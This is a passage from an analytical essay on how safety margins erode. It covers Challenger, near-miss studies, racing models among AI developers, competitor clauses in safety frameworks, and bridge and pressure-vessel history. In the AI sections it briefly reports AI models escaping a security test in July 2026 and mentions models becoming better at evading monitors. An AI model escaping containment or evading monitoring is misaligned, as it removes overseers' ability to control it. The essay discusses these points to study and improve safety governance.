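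The two accounts explain different parts of the story. Vaughan's fits the O-rings better, because nobody at NASA chose to accept erosion to save money. The proposal to cut software testing is clearly fine-tuning. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Slater and Pomeroy, 2024) criticizes analysts for too often settling on a single cause, such as normalization of deviance, and applies two methods of systems analysis instead. The Commission's findings give this criticism some support. A design flaw, poor testing and reports that never reached senior managers all contributed to the disaster, and a bias in reading past flights would have done less damage without these other problems.

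Challenger is also studied because it ended badly. Engineers elsewhere must often have accepted an unexpected flaw, watched it for years and turned out to be right, but presidential commissions don't investigate those cases.

### Experiments on near misses

NASA counted a flight that returned with a scorched seal as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people generally treat near misses as successes. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss similarly to the successful one, but rated the manager who failed significantly differently.

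In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants choose between a safer and a riskier option. They gave two groups the same data on failures, but one of the groups also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

The participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimates of the probability. That is harder to defend than lowering the estimates a little, which might have been reasonable. A danger that has come up several times without causing a failure may be less dangerous than it looked.

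The way a near miss is described can reverse its effect on how much risk people take. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports that participants were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane if they had heard about an earlier near miss that did no harm. A near miss with conspicuous bad consequences did not have this effect. The harmless near miss seems to have made people less likely to protect themselves by making them more optimistic, since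 their general appetite for risk stayed the same.

Expertise gives little protection against this effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports on studies of floods and hurricanes in which both risk professionals and the general public took fewer precautions after a near miss. The effect has therefore appeared repeatedly, across several hazards and kinds of people. But Dillon and Tinsley took part in all of these studies, and replication by a different team would be stronger support. Most of the choices were also hypothetical. A participant who sends an imaginary crew into danger has less to lose than Mulloy had, and does not have months of engineering data to consult.

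### When a clean record is good evidence

A clean record can still be strong evidence of safety if it covers enough trials. An aircraft type that makes 1,000 flights a day can complete 3,000 flights without a crash in three days, which is strong evidence that the chance of a crash is below 1 in 1,000 per flight. Three million flights without a crash would be strong evidence that the chance is below 1 in a million.

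The trials also have to be independent and alike. If a hundred bridges in one county survive the same mild winter, that is not a hundred separate pieces of evidence. And a thousand launches in warm weather would not have shown much about a launch at 31°F.

Measuring the margin directly is usually much quicker than waiting for failures. Suppose the owner of the bridge in the table records the peak load every year for twenty years and tests twenty similar beams until they break. Under the same assumptions, these forty measurements would give the factor of safety to within about 6%. That is easily enough to distinguish 2.0 from 1.5, which twenty years without a collapse cannot do. The measurements would not reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of, but twenty years without a collapse probably would not rule one out either.

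NASA recovered nearly all of its shuttle boosters and could inspect their O-rings. Feynman pointed out that a machine with a substantial chance of failure normally gives warning through faults and near failures. Counting only disasters ignores these warnings. A record without failures is therefore better evidence of safety if it also has no unexplained faults than if it includes many waivers.

### From one AI model to the next

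AI developers can collect trials faster than any airline. If people hold 10 million conversations with a model and none leads to serious harm, the formula puts the rate of serious harm below about 3 in 10 million.

Most conversations in a period without failures are about ordinary tasks, such as recipes and spreadsheets. If the developer is worried about weapons, the relevant trials are serious attempts to get help with one. If there were ten such attempts and all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The developer may not know whether there were ten attempts or none. The trials also aren't independent. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a trick that defeats the safeguards in one conversation will probably work in many others.

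A new model also breaks the requirement that trials be alike. If it can do something dangerous that its predecessor could not, the predecessor's record contains no trials of that ability. NASA was in the same position with cold launches, except that an AI developer deliberately enters untested conditions with every generation. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring new evidence of safety for each more capable generation. Some of the old record should still apply. For example, if the developer keeps the same monitoring system and mostly the same customers, its experience with them remains relevant. But that experience is evidence about the model's surroundings, and it becomes weaker evidence if the new model is better at evading monitors.

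Suppose a developer uses a capability limit to keep a model away from certain tasks for two years, and nothing bad happens. The limit may have prevented a disaster, or the model may have been harmless without it. Two years without failures are about equally likely in both cases, so they give almost no reason to prefer either explanation. Yet people who want to lift the limit can cite those years, and a limit that works better gives them a cleaner record to cite. To find out whether the limit is still necessary, somebody has to test the model without it in a place where a failure can do little damage.

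### Is deviance becoming normal in AI companies?

Barkett and colleagues argue that it is. They compare AI developers with the organisations behind three disasters: Challenger, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance. The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. Outside oversight loses its independence.

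At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and the instruments were too confusing for operators to tell what was happening in the reactor. Barkett and colleagues blame years of small faults that staff had worked around informally instead of reporting. They acknowledge that most scholars instead blame a system so complex and closely connected that some failures were bound to spread. The two explanations are compatible, but the case does not clearly favour theirs.

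The paper's claim of a common pattern is weaker than it first appears. The abstract describes mechanisms common to all three disasters, but the text matches each disaster mainly with one or two, and later says that mechanisms which "appeared singly" in history appear together in AI. All three cases are also failures, chosen because investigators documented them well. Without comparison cases of organisations that faced similar pressures and avoided disaster, there is no way to tell how dangerous the pattern is. The paper acknowledges that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure". It also cites a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which suggests that normalization is common. If so, most instances presumably don't end in catastrophe.

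The evidence about AI is strongest on oversight, because developers write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies, as anyone can check by reading them. On secrecy, the paper relies mainly on safety researchers who left their companies and complained publicly that products came first. Their testimony deserves weight, although people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. On production pressure, the paper asserts that the burden of proof has shifted just as it did at NASA. Three of the four works it cites for this discuss AI races in general and date from 2018 or earlier, before the present competition began.

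The evidence for false assurance, the mechanism closest to success pressure, is even weaker. According to the paper, each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for strict standards for the next. That is plausible, but the paper does not identify a meeting, document or decision in which a developer relaxed a standard because earlier models had caused no harm. In its most striking example, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test in July 2026. The escape shows that containment failed, but not that earlier successes had made anyone careless about containment, which would be necessary for normalization of deviance.

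Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof" and that departures and rewritten policies could equally come from organisations that are learning. They think AI companies are much more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough. They also say it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal.

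The paper proposes a test that could separate the two explanations. Researchers would compare the dates of changes to each company's safety policy with the dates of outside events. A company that is learning should change its policy after new safety findings, whereas one where deviance is becoming normal should change it after competitors' moves and loosen its rules over time. The paper leaves this work to others, and it will not be easy, because a company that releases a new model often publishes new safety findings and answers a rival in the same week.

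## How competition and cost push limits outward

A limit can loosen even if nobody misreads a clean record. Staff look for easier ways to work, managers look for cheaper ones, and companies respond to their rivals. Each choice can use up part of a margin and still look sensible to the person who makes it.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen had studied industrial safety in Denmark for decades. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes an organisation's daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. At the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the organisation can afford. At the boundary of unacceptable workload, there is more work than the staff can or will do. At the boundary of acceptable performance, people lose control of the process and an accident may follow.

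Instructions never settle every detail, so people constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Rasmussen compares these to the random movements of gas molecules. Two steady pressures give these otherwise random variations a direction. Managers press for lower costs, which moves work away from economic failure, and staff find methods that take less effort, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Both pressures push work towards the boundary where accidents happen. A safety campaign pushes back only while someone keeps it going.

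People usually can't see this boundary in time to stop. Hazardous industrial plants have several layers of defence, so dropping one has no visible effect. How much one person can safely drop also depends on what people in other departments have already dropped. In an AI company, for example, one team might shorten a safety test, another might give an AI agent wider permissions, and another might make a misuse detector less sensitive, each relying on the other two defences.

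The car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions in six areas, from ship design to traffic scheduling. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries came aboard overweight, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Managers were short of time and had moved the ship to a route where the berth required a different docking procedure. No department could easily see how these choices combined. One person's act then set off the accident, but Rasmussen thinks something else would very likely have caused it later if an extra precaution had prevented such an act.

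He cites court reports on Zeebrugge, the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough, and the Chernobyl reactor as evidence that organisations drift towards accidents under pressure to cut costs. Like Challenger, these cases show that drift can end in disaster, but not how often it does. Investigators who know the outcome can also too easily find a series of events that seems to lead to it.

The model also cannot predict when an accident will happen, because it has no unit for the distance to the boundary and no figure for the speed of the drift. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) explains why measurement is hard even in software, where data are plentiful. Many useful signals are shares of a total, such as the share of effort spent on each task. When one share rises, another must fall, so a harmless change of priorities can look like growing danger. Engineers also rebuild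 software so often that a monitoring system goes out of date before the rare events that would test it occur.

The model does predict that people will use up extra margin, which matters for capability limits. Rasmussen's examples are radar and anti-lock car brakes, safety improvements that people offset by changing their behaviour. He thought it might be safer to work close to a known boundary than to require large margins that are "likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure". He therefore wanted to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. AI developers would struggle to follow this advice because nobody can yet say where the boundary lies.

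### A game between two developers

Costs put pressure on a company to relax its capability limits even if it has no rivals. A simple game shows how a rival adds to that pressure. Two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a capability limit or relax it. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B keeps its limit | B relaxes its limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
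| A relaxes its limit | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its limit, A gets 4 by relaxing its own and 3 by keeping it. If B relaxes, A gets 2 by relaxing and 1 by keeping. A does better by relaxing either way, and so does B. Both therefore relax, even if neither believes the limit was too strict, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had kept their limits.

Suppose an inspector has probability p of catching a developer that relaxes its limit, and imposes a penalty F when it does. The expected penalty for relaxing is then pF. In this game a developer gains 1 by relaxing whatever its rival does, so keeping the limit is stable when pF is at least 1. If the inspector catches only one breach in ten, the penalty must be at least ten times the gain.

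Developers that compete repeatedly may keep their limits without an inspector. Suppose each will permanently relax its limit once it sees that the other has done so. A developer that relaxes first gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. Keeping the limit is worthwhile if the developer values each round at least half as much as the one before. But this works only if rivals can see the breach and no single round is so valuable that its winner can ignore the rounds that follow.

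The game so far leaves out the danger that the limit is there to prevent. Suppose that if one or both developers relax their limits, each faces an expected loss of c from a catastrophe. If B keeps its limit, A gets 4 − c by relaxing, so it should keep its own limit when c is greater than 1. But if B relaxes, A gets 2 − c by relaxing and 1 − c by keeping its limit, so it should relax however large c is. When c is greater than 1, the prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes the stag hunt that Carlsmith described, in which each side does best by copying the other.

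Writers on AI races often stress only one half of this result. The philosophical essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that mutual restraint is stable when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning the race and D is the loss from a catastrophe. If D is nine times W, a chance of just over 10% is enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) focuses on the cancellation and concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe deters nobody from racing. In the small game, which half applies depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

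### How much safety a race uses up

Real developers also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and the team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team can win by cutting safety when μ is small, whereas capability mostly decides the race when μ is large.

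Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the team expects to gain εse/μ. It also adds a risk of ε to the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n, at a cost of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and run a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams run an 80% risk.

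If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the best team's lead over the next, Δ, matters. The best team chooses s = Δ/e, the most safety it can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. The table uses these equations with e = 1.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
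|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean a higher risk of disaster. The exception in the table is a race that depends mostly on skill and in which each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble in such a race, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. More information also tends to raise the risk, although public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

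Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach these outcomes gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' last cut. Safety margins would then erode even without an accident record to misread. But the model assumes that a team gains speed by cutting safety, so it can't be evidence that real teams do. It also covers only one race and doesn't allow agreements between teams.

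Information has the opposite effect in a contest that continues over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, both hold back without government involvement, and in between either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is compatible with the single-race result, where information lets a team see how close its rivals are, because in a continuing contest a firm can also use it to notice that a rival has stopped holding back and respond in time.

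The danger may have to be very high before self-interest alone restrains these firms. Suppose that safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, that profits grow at a rate k when both firms race, and that the yearly risk of disaster is constant once they pass the threshold. Racing together is more profitable for both firms than pacing together unless this risk exceeds (1 − g)k. For example, if safety advances at half the top speed and profits grow by 20% a year, the risk must exceed 10% a year before pacing is more profitable. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they accept far more danger than the public might.

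### Fewer firms, more firms and smaller budgets

A company's safety work and its capability work compete for the same chips and staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the market, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and carries more risk. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. The loss from a catastrophe therefore cancels out of the firm's decision, as it does in the two-developer game.

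Restricting resources such as computing power always slows the race in this model, but it can also make the result less safe. Smaller budgets reduce the risk from AGI when it arrives if many firms are competing, but increase it if there are only a few. This is probably because firms that expect to benefit from AGI want to spend part of any extra resources on safety, and cut safety too when resources are short. Caps on computing power like those that Aguirre and MIRI propose could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms, if they reduced safety research along with other work. A cap that applied only to training more capable models would avoid much of this problem.

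The Chicago model also suggests that a company acting alone could have some effect, because its competitors should slow down if it convincingly commits to slower and safer development. The economist Gan (2026) finds a weaker effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway and the chance falls to 57%, about 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

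These figures only illustrate how such a race could go. Gan takes the 75% from another group's worked scenario and adjusts the model until racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research, as they do in that scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, so the possible gain is much smaller.

The laboratories in Gan's model also behave as Rasmussen would have expected. When all of them must spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so in the model the incentive to race stays as strong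 as before.

Competition can occasionally slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may wait and let a rival discover the dangers first, although an advantage for the first company to market leads to premature release.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such races, in which 338 people competed in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them ahead one step, or unsafe development, which moved them ahead one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

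The researchers had predicted that players would choose safety more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. In one version of that analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose unsafe development, but this result was statistically weaker. Every player had an opponent, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without one. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, unlike a shared catastrophe.

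### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several AI developers take competitors into account in their release rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an October 2025 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen published safety frameworks, at least six of which explicitly or implicitly compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025).

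Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, if another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since rewritten, set looser conditions. If a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

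Anthropic, Google and OpenAI added or widened these clauses within about six months. In 2023 OpenAI's framework had no such clause, and Anthropic's clause applied only in an "extreme emergency" and required consultation with governments. Google's first framework, in 2024, had none. Anthropic widened its clause in October 2024, Google added one in February 2025 and OpenAI followed in April. The timing is consistent with competitive pressure, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that explain their clauses, give a different reason. They argue that one company's safeguards prevent little harm if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. If a company learned that this was true in a particular case, that new knowledge could justify relaxing its safeguards.

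Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could show that matching a rival's weaker safeguards adds no meaningful risk. The company would have to know what the rival's model can do, though it has trouble measuring what its own can do. It would also have to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, though developers keep some safeguards secret. For deliberate misuse, the claim holds only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, the claim mostly fails because a second unsafe model exposes more people.

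Even if companies judge each change accurately, the changes could add up to a large increase in risk. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice slowly heating water. Suppose five companies each make five changes, and each change raises the total risk by 2%, an amount nobody considers meaningful. After all 25 changes, the risk is 1.02<sup>25</sup>, or about 1.64, times its original level. Each change looked harmless because the company making it compared the new risk with the level just before, which already included all earlier changes.

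OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer partly guards against this. If two companies both kept such a promise, they could not lead each other to weaken their safeguards step by step. But a third company without such a promise could lead both to weaken theirs, since they would need to stay only slightly more protective than it. The GovAI brief also warns of this "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible developer sets the standard. The brief describes what the clauses allow and reports no case of a company using one.

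### When caution pays

Amodei accepts that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks companies can counteract it with a "race to the top" that depends largely on recruitment. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

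In the two-developer game, this is a bonus for keeping the limit. If the extra recruits and customers are worth b, keeping the limit is stable when b + pF is at least 1, so a large enough bonus could make it stable without a penalty. Williams and colleagues also see commercial advantages in caution, including customers' trust, a head start on future regulation and some protection for the company's reputation after an incident. But recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, which includes a published policy but usually not a decision to skip a test.

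The evidence for the race to the top is mainly Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in believing it. He doesn't name the practices that spread or say how many rivals adopted them. Their cost is also unclear, and it matters because an inexpensive practice could spread through recruitment even if a limit that loses a company months of sales could not.

Companies have clearer reasons to prevent ordinary failures than rare catastrophes. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. It also argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities. Customers learn from failures they experience,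 but a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening will usually not occur, so they have nothing to learn from. Capability limits mostly address rare catastrophes, so the market does the least to support them.

Liability could give companies a financial reason to be cautious even where customers do not notice caution. A company would suffer from a shared catastrophe whether or not it raced, so that harm does not affect its decision to race, but only the companies responsible would pay damages. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability deters unsafe release even when the risk is existential. Liability might also make companies hesitate to use their competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues point out that a company which recognises a danger, installs safeguards and later weakens them would struggle to argue in court that the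 harm was unforeseeable. Some courts also hold every contributor to a harm responsible, even if no single one could have prevented it.

The deterrent is weaker for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company is worth 50 times what it would gain by relaxing a limit, and there is a 1% chance that a court makes it pay, the expected penalty is at most half the gain, so relaxing the limit is still profitable. No court would exist after an existential catastrophe, so deterrence would require the company to pay for the risk in advance, for example through insurance premiums that rise when it weakens its safeguards.

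## Engineering margins that shrank, and what followed

Success and competition led engineers to reduce safety margins long before they put pressure on AI companies. The best-known results are collapsed bridges, but after a collapse any earlier saving looks reckless. Pressure vessels and nuclear reactors are a useful check on that hindsight, because engineers reduced the margins on them openly, under published rules and for stated reasons.

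### Five bridge failures

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. According to Sean Brady, a forensic engineer, they found a pattern in which a weakness in a well-established type of bridge ended in collapse. Before the collapses Sibly analysed, spans were getting longer, structures were becoming more slender, engineers were growing more confident in their calculations, or factors of safety were falling. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* reports that several of these changes usually occurred together.

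The earliest case is a railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester. Foundries in the 1840s rarely cast iron beams longer than about 30 feet, so engineers crossed wider gaps by joining beams end to end and adding wrought-iron ties as a precaution. The Dee Bridge extended this design to 95 feet, with a factor of safety of only 1.5, according to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*. The government inspector who passed it in 1846 disliked the design. Petroski (*American Scientist*, 2004) cites a historian's view that the inspector virtually admitted approving the bridge because so many similar ones seemed sound. In May 1847 workers added five inches of ballast to the deck, and the bridge fell soon afterwards. Its beams had buckled sideways, which the ties had made more likely by squeezing and bending them. The approval is an example of margin erosion because it relied on the success of shorter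 bridges.

The Tay Bridge in Scotland fits the pattern less well, because its collapse looks more like the result of poor engineering than of the erosion of a margin that had once been adequate. It was the longest bridge in the world when it opened in 1878, but none of its spans was unusually long. Its engineer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed barely one-fifth of the wind force that the bridge may have met in a storm in December 1879. The storm blew the highest girders into the river, along with a train carrying 75 passengers. The president of the court of inquiry called the bridge badly designed, built and maintained, and researchers who later enhanced photographs of the wreckage found many broken fastenings.

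The Quebec Bridge was to have the longest cantilever span in the world, at 1,800 feet. Parts of it buckled during construction in 1907, and 75 of the 86 workers on it died. The span was only about 5% longer than that of Scotland's Forth Bridge, so length alone does not explain the collapse. A royal commission found that the engineers had worked in a disorganised way and had not taken the size of the structure seriously enough. The chief consulting engineer supervised from a distance, and the principal designer visited the site but had no field experience to help him interpret the warning signs.

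The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is the clearest case of gradual erosion. In the 1850s John Roebling studied suspension bridges that wind had destroyed. He and his contemporaries added stiffening trusses and extra stays to hold the deck steady. These worked so well that by the 1900s, in Sibly and Walker's words, "the possibility of an aerodynamic failure seemed very remote". Later designers regarded the stays as redundant and gradually left out the trusses too. The trusses looked unnecessary because they had worked, and a capability limit that prevents harm can look unnecessary for the same reason.

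By the late 1930s several slender new bridges were moving noticeably in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge swung hard enough to risk destroying itself. Engineers added cables to some of these bridges but could not agree on where to put them. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1940 anyway, with a main span 72 times as long as the bridge was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. It collapsed the same year in a 42-mile-an-hour wind, and investigators concluded that its design had followed accepted practice.

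Around 1970, steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne. Their thin plates buckled because of stresses left by welding and small irregularities in shape. Brady reports that warnings preceded these failures too, but he does not describe them, so it is hard to judge how clear they were.

### How a margin can vanish while the official factor stays the same

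Sibly and Walker found a common mechanism. In early examples of each type of bridge, some effect had little influence on strength or stability. As the bridges grew, that effect became the most important one, and the usual design method did not account for it.

A simple strut shows how this can happen. A strut under compression can fail by crushing or by bowing sideways. The load that crushes it does not depend on its length, but the load that makes it bow falls with the square of its length. Suppose a short strut has a factor of safety of 2 against crushing and 4 against bowing, and designers check only crushing because it has always had the smaller margin. If they make the strut one and a half times as long, the factor against bowing drops to 4/1.5², or about 1.8. At twice the length it is 4/2² = 1, which leaves no margin, even though the designers' calculation still gives 2.

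The margin against any danger can shrink unnoticed if that danger grows faster than the one designers check. This does not explain the Quebec collapse, because engineers knew about bowing struts long before 1907. At Tacoma Narrows, nobody cut the factor of safety against movement in the wind, because nobody had calculated one. An owner who watches only the official factor will not see this erosion and may sincerely report that the margin has not changed.

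### Does a type of bridge fail every thirty years?

The five failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that one generation of engineers may not pass on everything it knows to the next, an idea Petroski has developed. The people who introduce a type of bridge know its weaknesses because they had to overcome them. Their successors inherit a method that works and forget its limits, until somebody has, in Sibly and Walker's words, "simply extended the design method once too often".

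This explanation fits Tacoma Narrows, although the collapse came more than eighty years after Roebling's warnings, which is closer to three generations than one. It fits some other cases badly. The Dee Bridge was built during a railway boom, when most of its predecessors were probably only a few years old, and its inspector knew the objections to the design. The Quebec collapse came 17 years after the Forth Bridge opened, well within a single career.

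The regular timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Five failures give only four intervals, and Sibly and Walker chose the failures afterwards from a much longer list. They offered the timing for discussion, not as a serious finding.

Petroski speculated in the early 1990s that another dramatic bridge failure might come around 2000. He thought the most likely candidate was the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables that run straight to its towers. When he reviewed the forecast in 2004, no completed cable-stayed bridge had suffered a catastrophic failure. He pointed instead to two footbridges. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris swayed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed in June 2000, three days after it opened. Walkers push sideways at half the frequency of their footsteps, and both bridges naturally swayed at close to that frequency. Once a bridge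 began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance and made it sway more. The Paris bridge had passed a test with 150 people dancing on it, but the test evidently did not reproduce the problem.

Neither footbridge fell. In a 2006 article for AISC, the American steel construction institute, Petroski argued that the London closure "could be interpreted as a major bridge failure". Yet he leaves out the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which collapsed in 2007, on the grounds that undersized steel plates caused the failure rather than a new type of behaviour. This is reasonable if the theory is about failure mechanisms, but the same rule would arguably exclude the Tay Bridge, which would make the first interval 60 years.

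Coincidence could also easily have seemed to confirm the forecast. If any failure within five years of the due date counts as confirmation, 11 years out of every 30 qualify, and a bridge problem at a random date has a 37% chance of falling in one of them. With three such problems in each 30-year period, the chance that at least one confirms the forecast is about 75%. Petroski also allowed that the real failure might be late, and he named 2030 as the next date.

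Nobody in this debate has counted the bridges whose margins shrank safely, and cable-stayed bridges may be among them. Their early designers intended them for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by 2006 engineers were designing spans of more than 3,000. Many of the cables shook unexpectedly, often in combined wind and rain. On China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, they swung by as much as four feet. Engineers there fitted a damper to one cable, saw that it stayed still while neighbouring cables swayed, and then fitted dampers to the rest. Petroski worries that such repairs make engineers confident without giving them a full understanding of the problem. His concern is fair, but these engineers did notice a warning, test a remedy and measure the result. The builders of Tacoma Narrows did not manage all of that before the bridge collapsed.

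The claim about mechanism does not depend on the dates. Investigators found a physical cause for each collapse, and at least in the Dee, Tacoma and footbridge cases, designers of earlier, smaller structures could safely ignore that cause. But as with Rasmussen's accidents, a list of failures cannot show how often such designs fail.

### Thinner pressure vessels

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code for boilers and pressure vessels. Designers calculate how much stress a vessel may bear by dividing the steel's tensile strength, the stress at which it breaks, by a design factor. This factor was about 5 in the code's early decades and later 4. In 1999 ASME lowered it to 3.5 for power boilers and for vessels built under Division 1, the ordinary rules, according to The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000).

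ASME did not change the code's second limit on stress, which is the yield strength divided by 1.5. Yield strength is the stress at which steel begins to deform permanently. For a steel with a tensile strength of 490 megapascals and a yield strength of 260, the tensile limit rose from 490/4 = 122.5 to 490/3.5 = 140. This was still below the yield limit of 173, so the vessel's wall could be about 12.5% thinner. With a yield strength of 195, the yield limit would be 130, and the wall could be only about 6% thinner. The second limit therefore preserved part of the margin for steels that yield at low stress.

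ASME's stated reasons were half a century of progress in steelmaking, welding and inspection, and a better understanding of how steel resists cracking. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) had reviewed tests that pressurised vessels until they burst, data on failures, and other countries' codes. The owner of the 20-tonne beam would need this kind of evidence before raising its load.

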